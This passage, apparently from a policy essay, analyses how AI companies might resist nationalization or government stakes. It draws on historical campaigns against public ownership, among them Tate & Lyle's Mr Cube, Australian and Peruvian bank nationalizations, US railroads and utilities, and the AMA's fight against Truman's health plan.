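The plan includes no "golden parachute for the executives or investors", and would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service. Shareholders would have little left to defend by then, so they might not resist much, but many researchers would surely leave for any private laboratory still able to pay them. The plan does not specify what would happen to the companies' suppliers. According to Zinner, Anthropic alone has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If the government kept those contracts, a takeover would rescue the suppliers, who might become its strongest supporters, but canceling them would turn some of the country's largest companies against the plan.

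By December 2026 investors had backed Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the flotation and expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. Together these sums are more than three times the $70.7 billion it has to pay by the end of September 2027. OpenAI looks more vulnerable. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts its operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's, but investors value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and it is far from collapse.

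A crash would make investors more willing to accept a takeover but give voters less reason to want one. Much of the appeal of the Sanders fund is that the public would get a share of AI's profits, and a failed company has none. Many people who would happily take half of a $1.5 trillion company would call it a bailout if the government bought the same company after a crash.

### The quarrel over regulation

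Axios reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in early 2026 and was the group's only publicly known donor that spring. Sledge later put Anthropic's total gifts at $40 million, all barred from use in elections, though the group had enough other money to pay for its super PACs.

The donors to Leading the Future want lighter rules. Adam Kovacevich, the trade group leader, told Rogelberg that the network might never have formed if Anthropic hadn't promoted state AI laws. The donors and Anthropic disagree about how the government should regulate private AI companies, but both assume that the companies will stay private.

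OpenAI and NetChoice responded separately to the idea of public ownership, and Amodei didn't mention it in his June essay. The companies had little reason to campaign together against a bill with one sponsor, so we can't infer much from their separate responses about what they would do if it had a chance of passing.

### How the size of the demand matters

A company might accept a public stake if it expected to gain an advantage over its rivals. If its owners give up a fraction s of their shares, they gain only if the company's value then rises by more than s/(1 − s), which is 5.3 percent for a 5 percent stake. OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, would have to gain about $66 billion in value. That might be possible if the government gave it large contracts or approved its models faster than Anthropic's.

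If the government took a 50 percent stake in a company, the company's value would have to double for its existing investors to break even. Harm to rivals could hardly raise the value that much, because the same law would take half of every competitor. So the Sanders bill should unite companies that disagree about regulation, while a demand for a 5 percent stake could easily divide them.

A takeover of one company would divide them even more. Fortune (2026) reported that after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models by June and promised to use several providers. These decisions were about contracts, but they show that rivals can gain when the government punishes one company. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc,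 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Rivals would also have to worry about being taken over next. Suppose that a takeover of Anthropic made OpenAI 10 percent more valuable, and that OpenAI's owners had previously seen a 5 percent chance of losing half their company. They would come out ahead unless that chance rose above about 23 percent. They might therefore stay quiet if they thought the president's quarrel was only with Anthropic, and object if he seemed to want to take over the whole industry.

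Shared investors would push the companies to stand together. Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would gain much less from a takeover that moved customers from one to the other. But their new Anthropic shares carry no general voting rights, and both investors depend on the government, Microsoft for contracts and Nvidia for permission to sell chips to China.

The government could also divide the companies by offering them different alternatives to nationalization. OpenAI has shown it would give up some shares, and Anthropic has shown it would accept strict testing of its models. If a takeover began to look likely, each might try to make a separate deal, as Britain's large banks pursued their own interests once they knew harsh reforms were coming.

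## How sugar refiners and banks defeated nationalization in Britain, Australia and Peru

Around 1950, sugar refiners, insurers and banks escaped takeovers planned by Labour governments in Britain and Australia, and Peru's banks escaped a similar plan after 1987. These industries campaigned against nationalization itself, unlike most of the AI industry's political spending, so their cases are a more direct test of whether companies can stop it. It is less clear that the campaigns were the reason they escaped.

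### Tate & Lyle and Mr Cube

By April 1949, Clement Attlee's Labour government had nationalized Britain's coal mines, railways and electricity. That month the party published a draft program, *Labour Believes in Britain*, which proposed taking over all sugar refining, along with cement, wholesale meat and industrial assurance (small life insurance policies whose premiums agents collected at the door).

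Tate & Lyle refined about 53 percent of Britain's sugar. A later tax dispute made much of its campaign against nationalization public. The Court of Appeal's *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1953) describes how the company hired a public relations group, Aims of Industry, under a contract dated March 31, 1949, shortly before Labour's program appeared. The company agreed to pay the group £5,000 a year and set aside £75,000 for it to spend. By October 1 the group had spent £29,398, including £15,339 specifically on opposing nationalization. The case covered only that year, so it doesn't give the cost of the later campaign.

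Industrialists with ties to the Conservative Party had founded Aims of Industry in 1942 to resist state intervention in the economy, according to Mustchin's *Right-Wing Pressure Groups and the Anti-Union 'Movement' in Britain* (2019). The group's budget in the early 1950s was about £120,000 a year, which Mustchin equates to £3.2 million in 2018. At that rate, Tate & Lyle's £75,000 was worth about £2 million, well under half of what Leading the Future spent attacking Alex Bores in one primary.

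The company could reach so many people with so few resources because it controlled the packaging. Time's *Advertising Sugar Slogans* (1949) reported that it sold two million cartons a day, printed with slogans such as "Tate, Not State". Assuming a five-day week, it sold more than 300 million cartons between July and the general election the following February, or about six for every person in Britain. The government still rationed sugar, and wartime zoning rules stopped many shoppers from choosing another refiner's product. In the letter *Propaganda and the Election*, Tate & Lyle director Runge (1950) complained about the zoning rules, although they guaranteed the campaign an audience.

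That summer the company added Mr Cube, a cartoon sugar lump who appeared on packets, delivery trucks, press advertisements and free ration-book holders. Shopkeepers handed out millions of leaflets. Richard Dimbleby, a famous broadcaster, interviewed contented refinery workers for a film and for records. Hansard (1949), the official record of debates, shows that in July a Labour member of Parliament objected to political propaganda on rationed food, but the Ministry of Food said it had no power to intervene.

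Tate & Lyle also had good political connections. The historian Ron Noon notes that its president, Lord Lyle, was a former Conservative member of Parliament and a close friend of Winston Churchill, the party's leader, and that most newspapers supported the Conservatives. Runge insisted that the company was not trying to influence the election and would stop campaigning as soon as Labour took sugar off its nationalization list. But only Labour wanted to nationalize sugar, so any voter persuaded by the Mr Cube campaign had a reason to vote against Labour.

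Labour handled Tate & Lyle badly. The House of Lords' *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1954) records that the party's policy committee refused to meet a deputation of the company's directors. This gave the directors a grievance to publicize. In December 1949 the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, suggested that campaigns like theirs might count as illegal election spending. The Spectator's *Mr. Cube and the Law* (1950) pointed out that the offense required an intention to help a candidate, a requirement Shawcross had admitted only in a later written answer.

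The warning still frightened most of the industries. By late January, every threatened organization except Tate & Lyle had covered its posters and toned down its campaign, according to The Spectator's *Election Notes* (1950). The warning also gave Mr Cube a lot of free publicity, for which another director later thanked the government. American courts protect independent political spending much more strongly, so a president would find it harder to silence AI companies with such a warning.

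In 1954 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let Tate & Lyle deduct the anti-nationalization spending from its taxable profits. The company's lawyer conceded that the result would have been different if Labour had planned to buy the company's stock instead of its business, because a change of shareholders doesn't threaten the trade.

### How much Mr Cube explains

Despite the campaign, Labour kept sugar on its list of industries to nationalize in its manifesto of January 1950, along with cement and wholesale meat, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Election Manifesto*. At the election in February, Labour's majority in the House of Commons fell from 146 seats to six.

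The historian David Kynaston, quoted in *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube* (2013), calls the Mr Cube campaign "astonishingly effective". Lord Lyle told stockholders in 1951 that they had "won the first round" with Mr Cube's help. Ralph Miliband, a Marxist political scientist, blamed Labour's defeat partly on propaganda by big business, including Tate & Lyle. Both Lyle and Miliband had a reason to exaggerate the campaign's effect, since Lyle wanted credit for the result and Miliband wanted to blame capitalists for it.

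*The fall of the Attlee Government, 1951* (Crowcroft and Theakston, 2013) finds none of the usual explanations convincing by itself. The Conservatives had led the opinion polls for most of the time since the second half of 1947, long before Mr Cube appeared. New constituency boundaries cost Labour about 35 seats. On the old boundaries it might have kept a majority of about 60, more than enough to nationalize sugar. Mr Cube can therefore have contributed only to the rest of the fall in Labour's majority, from 146 to about 60, along with food rationing, petrol rationing, devaluation and voters' other grievances in 1949.

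Labour had a majority of six, so it would lose a vote if four of its members sided with the opposition. It never brought in a sugar bill, though the National Archives' *Ministry of Food* shows that officials were still preparing plans for parts of the food industry in 1951. In October of that year, a swing of 0.9 percent put the Conservatives in power, even though Labour won 230,000 more votes. With a swing that small, the Mr Cube campaign may have been enough to tip the result, but so may the strains of the Korean War or Attlee's decision to hold the election during an economic crisis.

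Aims of Industry also opposed the nationalization of the railways in 1947 and advised the doctors who were fighting the creation of the National Health Service. Both campaigns failed. Labour still had its majority of 146 then, and had promised these measures to voters in 1945. Labour also nationalized the steel companies, despite their own campaign. Mustchin calls Aims of Industry's influence questionable, since state ownership grew for most of the next three decades. The Mr Cube campaign probably mattered most by adding to the pressure on a government that was already tired and unpopular.

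### The insurers' agents

British insurers already had agents visiting millions of homes to collect premiums, a network that no advertising budget could quickly buy. The Prudential alone had more than ten million policyholders. In September 1949 the companies set up about 400 committees of staff, from managers to canvassers, to send agents to explain how nationalization might harm people's policies. A spokesman said most of the country's 60,000 insurance agents opposed the plan, according to the Grey River Argus' *Insurance "Industry" In Britain Against Nationalisation* (1949). Many of the agents were also defending their own jobs.

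The insurers' campaign won a concession within two months. In November, *Insurance for Workers* (1949), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that Labour had given up outright nationalization. The companies would instead become member-owned societies supervised by a state-appointed board. Senior ministers, including James Griffiths, who was in charge of national insurance, had reportedly preferred the original plan.

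*Mutualisation* (Grigg 1950), a hostile article by a former war minister, found that Labour's 13-page pamphlet spent less than one page describing the new scheme and almost two assuring the staff that they would be better off. That is a good sign that Labour was worried about the agents. Grigg thought the party still wanted full state ownership and had changed its approach because pursuing it directly would lose too many votes.

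But the agents had help from inside the labor movement. Britain's consumer co-operatives were allied with the Labour Party and owned an insurance business that the original plan would have taken. The World Socialist Movement's *Labour Party trouble with the Co-operatives* describes their quarrel with the party over whether insurance should belong to the state or to co-operatives. Labour's new scheme moved towards the co-operatives' position, so they may have done as much as the agents to change the plan. Union pension funds that own AI shares could perhaps turn Democrats against nationalization in a similar way.

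The concession only partly helped shareholders, because Labour still planned to buy out their companies on "fair terms". That danger ended only when Labour lost the 1951 election.

### Australia's banks in court and at the polls

Australia's Labor government passed its bank nationalization into law, so the banks had to fight in court as well as in public. The conflict began over a section of a 1945 law that forced state and local governments to bank with the government-owned Commonwealth Bank. Melbourne's city council challenged that section, and the High Court struck it down in August 1947. The prime minister, Ben Chifley, feared that the banks would challenge the rest of the law next. He decided almost on the spur of the moment to nationalize them all, according to the Robert Menzies Institute's *Bank Nationalisation Bill*. The institute is named after Chifley's main opponent, but other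 accounts also describe a hurried decision.

The plan would have merged eight private banks, which employed 20,000 people and were worth about £1 billion, into one national institution. Chifley promised to pay the shareholders, guarantee deposits and protect employees' jobs (*Implementing a Labor Agenda*, Labor History). Parliament passed the law by Christmas. But Chifley announced the policy tersely and didn't campaign for it afterwards, tactics that Honest History's *Ben Chifley's botched attempt to nationalise Australia's banks* (2017) calls ill-judged.

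The banks responded at once. Their leader, Leslie McConnan of the National Bank, told reporters that "everyone's financial affairs will be subject to Government inspection and control", according to *Australian Cabinet Decides to Nationalise Private Banking Companies*, a newspaper report from the time. The banks advertised jointly in newspapers and on the radio, wrote to their customers and shareholders, and encouraged their staff to campaign in the evenings and on weekends. They wanted Chifley to drop the plan or put it to a referendum, and if he did neither, they wanted to help remove him at the next election, according to Banking Day's *Australia's banking nationalisation war re-examined*.

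The banks' employees were probably their greatest asset. Bank clerks were respectable, lived in nearly every town and knew many of their customers by name. There was about one clerk for every 380 Australians. American AI companies would need about 900,000 employees spread around the country to match that.

The Inverell Times' *Australia once voted to save the banks now the game has changed* puts the cost of the banks' campaign only at "untold millions", which is too vague to compare properly with the cost of Tate & Lyle's. Two opposition parties joined the banks' campaign. The Liberal leader, Robert Menzies, made defending the banks one of his main causes, and Earle Page, a former Country Party leader, hinted that his supporters might resist by force.

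#### What the judges stopped

The banks sued, and on August 11, 1948 the High Court found the law unconstitutional. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Bank Nationalisation Case*, the main reason was that a government banking monopoly would interfere with free trade between the states, which section 92 of the Australian constitution protects.

Some judges also objected that the law would have let the government appoint new directors to the private banks, with power over all their assets. Justice Owen Dixon called this a "circuitous device to acquire indirectly the substance" of ownership without paying just terms for it, according to Wikiwand's *Bank Nationalisation Case*. American courts needn't follow an Australian judge, but lawyers for AI companies could make the same argument against a law that gave government-appointed directors control of a company without compensating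 its owners.

The government appealed to the Privy Council in London, then Australia's highest court of appeal, and lost in July 1949. McConnan called the banks safe "until the next Federal election" and warned that the government still meant to nationalize them (*Good News, But This Not The End Of Nationalisation Scheme*).

These rulings kept the banks in private hands but did not free them from government control. *Another Bank Challenge Expected In Australia* reports that the 1945 law required the banks to keep £294 million in special accounts at the Commonwealth Bank and follow detailed instructions on lending. An AI company could win a similar lawsuit over its shares and still need the government's permission to train its next model.

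#### What the voters punished

Menzies defeated Chifley in December 1949. The banks had helped keep nationalization in the news for more than two years, through state elections, by-elections and a failed 1948 referendum on federal control of rents and prices. Chifley also did not repeal the invalid law, which let his opponents say he would try again (Labour History Canberra's *Chifley versus the banks*).

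Voters had other complaints, including petrol rationing and wartime controls that were still in force. New Zealand's voters had voted out their Labour government ten days earlier, which suggests that much of the anger was about postwar conditions. The banks' campaign very likely hurt Labor, but no one can say how many seats Labor lost because of it.

The judges struck down the law before the election, so the election didn't cause the law to fail. If they had upheld it, Chifley could have taken over the banks more than a year before the vote. The election did end the chance of a second attempt. The banks' lawyers were mostly responsible for defeating the law, and the banks' advertisements and clerks contributed to the election result.

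### Peru's law that failed in practice

On July 28, 1987, Peru's president, Alan García, announced that the state would take over the country's ten private banks, six finance companies and 17 insurers. He accused them of refusing to lend to the rural poor and helping money leave the country, and he froze banking operations while Congress considered the plan (Los Angeles Times, *Plan Includes Insurance Firms, Exchange Houses*). García was copying Mexico, which had nationalized its banks five years earlier, according to *International political economy of bank nationalization*.

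García seemed almost certain to win. Time's *Peru Mario Meets Crazy Horse* reported that polls showed about 60 percent of Peruvians behind him and that his party and its allies held 32 of the 60 seats in the Senate. Verasight found similar public support for the Sanders stock transfer, but Sanders lacks the presidency and the majority in Congress that García had.

The bankers were poor spokesmen for their cause because García was telling rallies that four rich business groups controlled the country's credit. The opposition found a much better one in Mario Vargas Llosa, Peru's most famous novelist, who argued that nationalization threatened democracy by giving the president too much power. He drew large crowds to protests that grew into a political party, the Liberty Movement. Country Studies' *Peru The Garcia Government, 1985 90* says the protests gave the nearly dead right a cause and a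 candidate. García's party expelled members who spoke against the measure, including a prominent senator.

Congress passed the law in October despite the protests. It promised compensation based on official audits and left out seven foreign banks that the government had first planned to include. Their exemption gave the foreign banks less reason to fight, but it also gave local bankers a new legal argument, that the law treated them worse than their foreign competitors. The local bankers promised to challenge the law at every stage (the Los Angeles Times' *33 Institutions Affected*).

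The banks then made the law very hard to carry out. The owners of Banco de Crédito, the largest, sold most of their shares to its employees, which undercut García's claim that he was taking the banks away from a few wealthy families. Police forced their way into financial institutions in mid-October, according to Multinational Monitor, and employees were still resisting at the end of the month. The government never gained lasting control of the biggest banks.

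Meanwhile, the economy was getting worse. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's nationalization of banks shakes business confidence* (1987), one banker claimed the takeover had scared away at least $100 million in trade credit. *The Peruvian debacle* (1989), a study from a university in Lima, concluded that the situation was still recoverable until García tried to take over the banks. But inflation was already heading for 100 percent a year when he announced the plan, and he had quarreled with foreign lenders two years earlier, so the banks' owners can't have caused most of the damage to the economy. Vargas Llosa ran for president in 1990 and lost.

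Of these cases, Peru is the strongest evidence that a determined president can fail to nationalize an industry, because García lost even after winning the vote in Congress. He needed bank employees to cooperate and judges to agree, and his government was too weak to force them. An American president would have far more capable agencies and much more money, but would still need the AI companies' researchers to cooperate.

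### What AI companies have and lack

Each of these industries had advantages that money alone could not provide. AI companies have some of them.

| Advantage | Who had it | Do AI companies have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A product in most kitchens or living rooms | Tate & Lyle | Yes, in chatbots, but many people distrust the companies |
| Staff who knew customers in every district | British insurers, Australian banks | No |
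| A major party firmly against the takeover | All four industries, though in Peru it grew out of the protests | Not reliably while Trump leads the Republicans |
| An admired spokesman from outside the industry | Peru's banks | Not so far |
| A strong constitutional case | Australian banks | Possibly, over compensation |

A chatbot could carry a political message even more cheaply than a sugar packet could, and could answer questions about it, but using it that way would be risky. In March 2024 the video app TikTok asked its American users to phone Congress about a bill to force its sale. Calls flooded congressional offices, and the House committee handling the bill approved it the same day by 50 votes to none. Legislators who already feared the app's influence had just seen the company use it to lobby them. An AI company that made its chatbot argue against public ownership would invite the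 same reaction, and would give Sanders a strong example of private power over what people read.

AI companies might do better with McConnan's argument about privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and money, and many would dislike having a government official on the board of the company that stores those conversations.

In most districts, AI companies have nobody to make their case in person. Insurance agents had called at the same houses for years, but people in an average American town may never meet anyone who works for OpenAI. The industry's most visible local presence is the data center, which makes it more enemies than friends. Giving employees shares won sympathy in Lima, but it would not do the same for AI companies, because their researchers already own shares and many of them are rich.

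AI companies have no party they can depend on, but that could change quickly. In 1949 the British Conservatives and Australian Liberals opposed nationalization on principle and expected that opposing it would win them votes. Trump likes the idea of public stakes, so today's Republicans would have trouble running against them. If a Democratic president proposed in 2029 to take half of each company, most Republicans would probably oppose it, and AI companies would have roughly the kind of ally that Tate & Lyle had.

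The owners also had time to organize. Tate & Lyle had two and a half years between Labour's program and its defeat, and the Australian banks had a year between Chifley's announcement and the High Court's ruling. Even in Peru, about eleven weeks passed between García's speech and the arrival of the police. A bill in Congress would give AI companies at least that long, but a president who used emergency powers might give them only a few days.

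## How American railroads, power companies and doctors fought public control

On December 26, 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson announced that the government would take control of nearly all the country's railroads. It did so two days later, at noon. The railroad owners did most of their political work afterwards, when they wanted their lines back. Power companies, doctors and two electric utilities in Maine later had months or years to campaign against public control, though not all of their opponents wanted nationalization.

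| Proposal | What the government would gain | Resemblance to nationalization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime railroad control, 1917 | Control of the lines, while owners kept title | Close, but temporary | Owners got the lines back in 1920 |
| Plumb Plan, 1919 | Ownership of all railroads, by purchase | Full | Congress did not pass it |
| Public power, 1920s and 1930s | Its own dams and power lines | Partial | Public power grew, but most companies stayed private |
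| Holding company law, 1935 | Power to break up utility groups | Regulation only | Passed in a weaker form |
| National health insurance, 1949 | A tax-funded insurance scheme | Public insurance, not state ownership | Never reached a floor vote |
| Maine's Question 3, 2023 | Ownership of two utilities, by purchase | Full, but in one state | Voters rejected it |

### The railroads in wartime

A law of August 1916 let the president take over transportation in wartime, so Wilson didn't have to ask Congress. (Harry Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills in 1952.) Wilson (1917) argued in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* that the war needed a single authority over the railroads. Hundreds of companies owned them, and the best route for a shipment often belonged to a competitor. A committee of railroad executives had tried to coordinate the lines, but it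 couldn't compensate companies that gave up traffic, and several had lost money following its orders.

The terms were generous. Wilson appointed his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, to run the system, but the companies' boards and staff could keep operating the lines until McAdoo ordered otherwise. The government would pay each company its average annual net operating income from the three years to June 1917, however little traffic it carried. Many investors had reason to welcome this guarantee, since bankrupt companies had owned about a sixth of the country's track in 1915.

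Because the government took controlling power, this was nationalization even though the owners kept their shares. It is the closest American precedent for the emergency AI project that Aschenbrenner expects. But Wilson's formula would pay OpenAI nothing, because the company's average operating income over three years would be a large loss. Its owners would want a payment based on the company's market value, which would cost far more. If the government refused, they would have much more reason to fight than the railroads' owners did.

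### The Plumb Plan and the return to private hands

In March 1918 Congress confirmed the payments and required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. The fighting stopped that November. A month later the owners' association decided to press for a prompt return, but only after Congress had passed "remedial" laws, according to the newspaper report *Railway Chiefs Want Roads Back*. The owners had good reason to wait, because wages and prices had risen sharply. In *Railroads and Government*, the Princeton economist Dixon (1922) thought most railroads would barely have escaped bankruptcy on their own that year, if at all.

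McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control to January 1924, which he said would allow a fair peacetime test of a unified system. Dixon saw some merit in this but thought it would have made the takeover permanent. The government had scattered each company's freight cars across the country, workers had come to think of themselves as employees of a national system, and the companies' debts to the government were growing. Dixon argued that after five more years the individual railroads would probably never have emerged from the "scrambling of the systems".

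Glenn Plumb, a lawyer for the railroad unions, openly wanted permanent public ownership. The Plumb Plan League's *Labor's Plan for Government Ownership and Democracy* (1919) proposed that the government issue bonds to buy the railroads. A board of 15 directors would run them, with five appointed by the president, five elected by the managers and five by the other employees. The government and the employees would split any surplus equally. The courts could review the purchase price, according to *Plumb Plan*, an encyclopedia entry.

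The league claimed the support of two million railroad employees. When the unions polled their members, 306,720 of the 308,186 who voted wanted to keep government control. But the plan, which became the Sims Bill, had little support in Congress. Even Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, thought it involved too much state control.

The railroads' owners opposed the plan and offered to accept much more regulation if the lines stayed private. Railroad executives proposed that the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, supervise new share and bond issues and set all rates, as long as the rates were high enough to cover costs and a fair return. This resembles Amodei's offer of strict testing for AI models, except that the railroads asked for a guaranteed level of revenue in exchange.

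The owners also had allies among their creditors. Insurance companies and savings banks held a large part of the railroads' bonds and formed a national association to defend them. One member, Metropolitan Life, had about $32 million invested in the New York Central alone. Dixon credits this association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with most of the section on rates in the final law. The Chamber's pamphlet *The National Chamber of Commerce* later cited the law as proof that the nation "does not want Government ownership or operation".

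Congress passed the law in February 1920, by 250 votes to 150 in the House and 47 to 17 in the Senate, and the companies got their railroads back on March 1. But the regulator gained new power over their securities, mergers and minimum rates. The government also continued much of the wartime guarantee for a few months.

The owners' lobbying probably influenced these terms more than it influenced the decision to return the lines. Wilson had rejected permanent nationalization in December 1918, though he admitted he had no other plan. Dixon thought the public was simply tired of wartime controls. Federal control hadn't clearly failed. Dixon judged its first year a success on the whole and doubted that private managers would have done much better in the second.

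Even a takeover that worked fairly well can be reversed. The railroads were much easier to return because the law included a return date and each railroad still existed as a company with its own track. An AI project would be harder to undo. If the government moved researchers from several companies into one group and had them train a model together, no company could take back its part of the model. AI companies that couldn't prevent an emergency takeover might therefore do best to lobby for a return date and for keeping their staff and models separate.

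### The power companies' publicity campaign

In the 1920s American power companies faced competition from the many cities that owned their electric systems. Senator George Norris of Nebraska also wanted the federal government to run a large wartime dam and power plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Neither the city systems nor Norris's plan would have taken over the whole industry, but a city that built its own system could drive out a private company, and sometimes bought the company's lines.

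The National Electric Light Association, the power companies' main trade group, ran the campaign against public control. It had 11,000 members by 1921. Samuel Insull, one of its leaders, controlled a huge group of utilities from Chicago. He had helped run wartime propaganda in Illinois, and in 1919 he set up a committee there to promote private utilities. Companies in other states copied it.

In 1928 Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana proposed that the Senate investigate the power industry. The companies' allies had the inquiry sent to the Federal Trade Commission instead, expecting gentler treatment. The commission spent about seven years on it and published the companies' letters and accounts.

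It found that the industry's committees sent free articles to newspapers, which often printed them without naming the source. Companies also bought advertising partly to win editors' goodwill. An Oregon news service that took money from power companies sent friendly editorials to thousands of small newspapers. International Paper and Power, which owned utilities in New England, had quietly bought stakes in several newspapers, including two in Boston.

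The committees also pressed schools and publishers to drop or change textbooks that praised public ownership. They gave pupils pamphlets, sent speakers to clubs and paid professors for lectures and research. The association's managing director, Merlin Aylesworth, told colleagues not to worry about the cost because "the public pays the expense". He meant that companies could count publicity as a business expense and recover it through electricity bills. The commission concluded that this was probably the largest peacetime propaganda campaign private interests had ever run in the United States.

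It's hard to say how well the campaign worked while it was secret. The number of city-owned electric systems fell by more than a third in the decade after 1923, but large private plants were also becoming much cheaper to run than small city ones. Congress passed bills for federal operation at Muscle Shoals in 1928 and 1931, and the companies' best protection was probably Presidents Coolidge and Hoover, who blocked them.

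That protection ended with the Depression. Insull's group collapsed in 1932, wiping out the savings of many small investors, some of whom had bought their shares from the company's employees. Franklin Roosevelt attacked both Insull and the industry's propaganda in his presidential campaign that fall. The association dissolved in February 1933, and the companies formed a new group, the Edison Electric Institute, partly to escape the old one's reputation. In May Roosevelt signed the law creating the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal company that took over Muscle Shoals and built more dams. In 1939 the TVA and local public systems bought out the region's main private utility for about $78.6 million.

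The commission's evidence made it much easier for Roosevelt to blame the industry once the Depression had ruined its investors. But the evidence wasn't enough by itself. The commission had been publishing it for years before Roosevelt took office, and Hoover vetoed the Muscle Shoals bill in the middle of the inquiry.

#### The faked telegrams

Roosevelt's next target was the utility holding company, which owns shares in other companies and often controls them with little money of its own. Suppose a holding company buys 51 percent of a utility, and a second holding company buys 51 percent of the first. The second can control the utility with about 26 percent of its value, and a third would need only about 13 percent. A February 1935 bill would have abolished most of these holding companies but left the utilities in private hands, so the fight was about regulation.

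The companies spent well over a million dollars opposing it, and Congress received a flood of letters and telegrams. In the summer, Representative Denis Driscoll of Pennsylvania noticed that suspiciously many telegrams from Warren, a small town in his district, came from people whose names began with the first letters of the alphabet. He wrote back to some of them, and they knew nothing about the messages.

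A Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama found that a utility agent had taken names from the city directory and that a teenage messenger had earned three cents for each signature he collected. More than 800 of the telegrams had gone to Driscoll, and someone had burned the originals.

The House had voted 216 to 146 on July 1 to reject compulsory abolition. In August, after the hearings, it accepted a compromise that still let a federal agency break up most of the large groups. The scandal probably helped the compromise pass, but its terms also gave the companies part of what they wanted. The companies fought the law in court until the Supreme Court upheld its registration rules in 1938, and the breakups took about 25 years.

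AI companies that fund nonprofits with secret donors risk similar exposure, particularly once committee chairs hostile to the industry can issue subpoenas. Faking a message from a voter costs far less now than it did in 1935. A legislator who received thousands of fluent letters against nationalization might suspect a chatbot had written them, and if an AI company turned out to be responsible, the letters would help Sanders more than the company.

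### The doctors and Truman's health insurance

In 1948 Truman unexpectedly won reelection with a Democratic Congress and pressed for national health insurance. Taxes would pay for everyone's hospital, medical and dental care, but doctors and hospitals would stay private. The American Medical Association, which represented about two-thirds of doctors, feared the plan would threaten their incomes and independence. It told its members to pay a special levy to raise $3.5 million, about $44 million in today's money.

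The association hired Whitaker and Baxter, a husband and wife whose California firm was the first in the country to specialize in political publicity. The firm had already helped defeat a state health insurance plan in California by one vote. Clem Whitaker's method was to "give the program a bad name", and he chose "socialized medicine". He also wanted doctors to steer patients into private insurance so they would have less reason to want the government's.

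*Why Doesn't the United States Have National Health Insurance?* (Alsan and Neberai, 2024) reconstructs the campaign from the firm's archives. The firm sent doctors about 50 million printed items, including pamphlets to hand to patients. Before the 1950 elections it bought full-page newspaper advertisements, and other businesses spent $19 million on their own advertisements supporting the doctors. That $19 million is about $240 million in today's money, more than six times what Leading the Future spent on candidates in 2026. The firm also wrote resolutions for clubs to send to Congress, and one Kiwanis Club left in the suggestion that it adapt the text to its own purposes.

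#### Measuring the effect

The study began as Alsan, Neberai and Ye (2024), in *Interest Groups, Ideology, and Indirect Lobbying*, and a 2025 revision has the fuller estimates. Its design relies on the fact that the campaign reached some places much more than others. Each place gets an exposure score with two parts:

- the number of pamphlets per person, multiplied by the share of local doctors who belonged to the association
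- the newspaper circulation of the advertisements per person, multiplied by the share of adults with more than five years of schooling, who were more likely to read them

The researchers put both parts on a common scale, added them, and compared places with high and low scores before and after the campaign began. They controlled for income, union membership, and anything about a state that stayed the same over time. If nothing else changed more in the high-exposure places at the same time, the difference is the campaign's effect. They measured the effect of raising exposure by one standard deviation, a common unit for how much places differ, which here was about one extra pamphlet or advertisement for every ten people.

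| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|
| Share of people with private medical insurance | Up about 2 percentage points, or a fifth of the growth after the campaign began |
| Support for Truman's plan | Down 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Local groups passing resolutions against the plan | Up 4.6 per 100,000 residents |
| Republican legislators' chance of opposing the plan when they spoke about health insurance | Up 3.7 percentage points |
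| Republican share of the vote for the House | No clear effect |

Alsan and Neberai also put the insurance effect at 13 million new enrollees, but the percentages are safer to use. Two percent of a population of about 150 million is only 3 million. The larger number seems to come from applying the one-fifth share to everyone who gained medical or hospital insurance, and many people gained both.

The evidence for the opinion results is weaker than for the insurance results. Only two polls before the campaign asked about plans like Truman's, and Gallup's wording changed over the period in ways that suited the doctors, such as increasingly calling the insurance "compulsory". Still, changes in wording would have affected people everywhere, and support fell more where the campaign was stronger. The campaign had no measurable effect on whether people had heard of the plan, so it seems to have changed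 their opinions without teaching them much about it.

Because the study compares places with one another, it can't measure the campaign's total effect on the country or show that the plan would have passed without the campaign. Many Southern Democrats voted with Republicans against Truman's domestic program. His plan never reached a vote in either chamber, so the nearest test was two votes on a proposal to give the plan's main champion in the administration a cabinet seat. Exposure to the campaign had no clear effect on the votes legislators cast in person. When the researchers also counted absent members who had recorded a position, Republicans from places with more exposure were about 5 percentage points more likely to oppose the proposal.

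Even so, this is the best statistical evidence that an industry can turn the public against a popular federal plan. Before the campaign, nearly 70 percent of people supported Truman's plan, about the same as the 64 to 69 percent who backed the Sanders stock transfer in Verasight's poll. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, defenders of existing policy usually lost when a president was pushing for change, as Truman was.

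The doctors had two advantages that AI companies would struggle to copy. First, patients trusted them and met them in private, and the pamphlets seem to have worked better where more doctors belonged to the association. Second, the doctors could offer a substitute for a government plan, insurance that people could use at once. OpenAI's proposed public stake is a similar substitute, but shares that return about $6 a year give people much less reason to give up on a government plan than insurance that pays for an operation.

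### Maine's vote on its power companies

On November 7, 2023, Maine voted on whether to take over Central Maine Power and Versant, which distributed 97 percent of the state's electricity. No state had ever replaced all its private utilities at once, according to PBS's *Maine voters reject new utilities proposal, approve a stop to foreign spending* (2023). Question 3 would have created a nonprofit, Pine Tree Power, to buy both companies whether or not they wanted to sell. Voters would have elected seven of its 13 directors, and those seven would have chosen the other six for their expertise. A private contractor would have run the grid and kept the existing workers.

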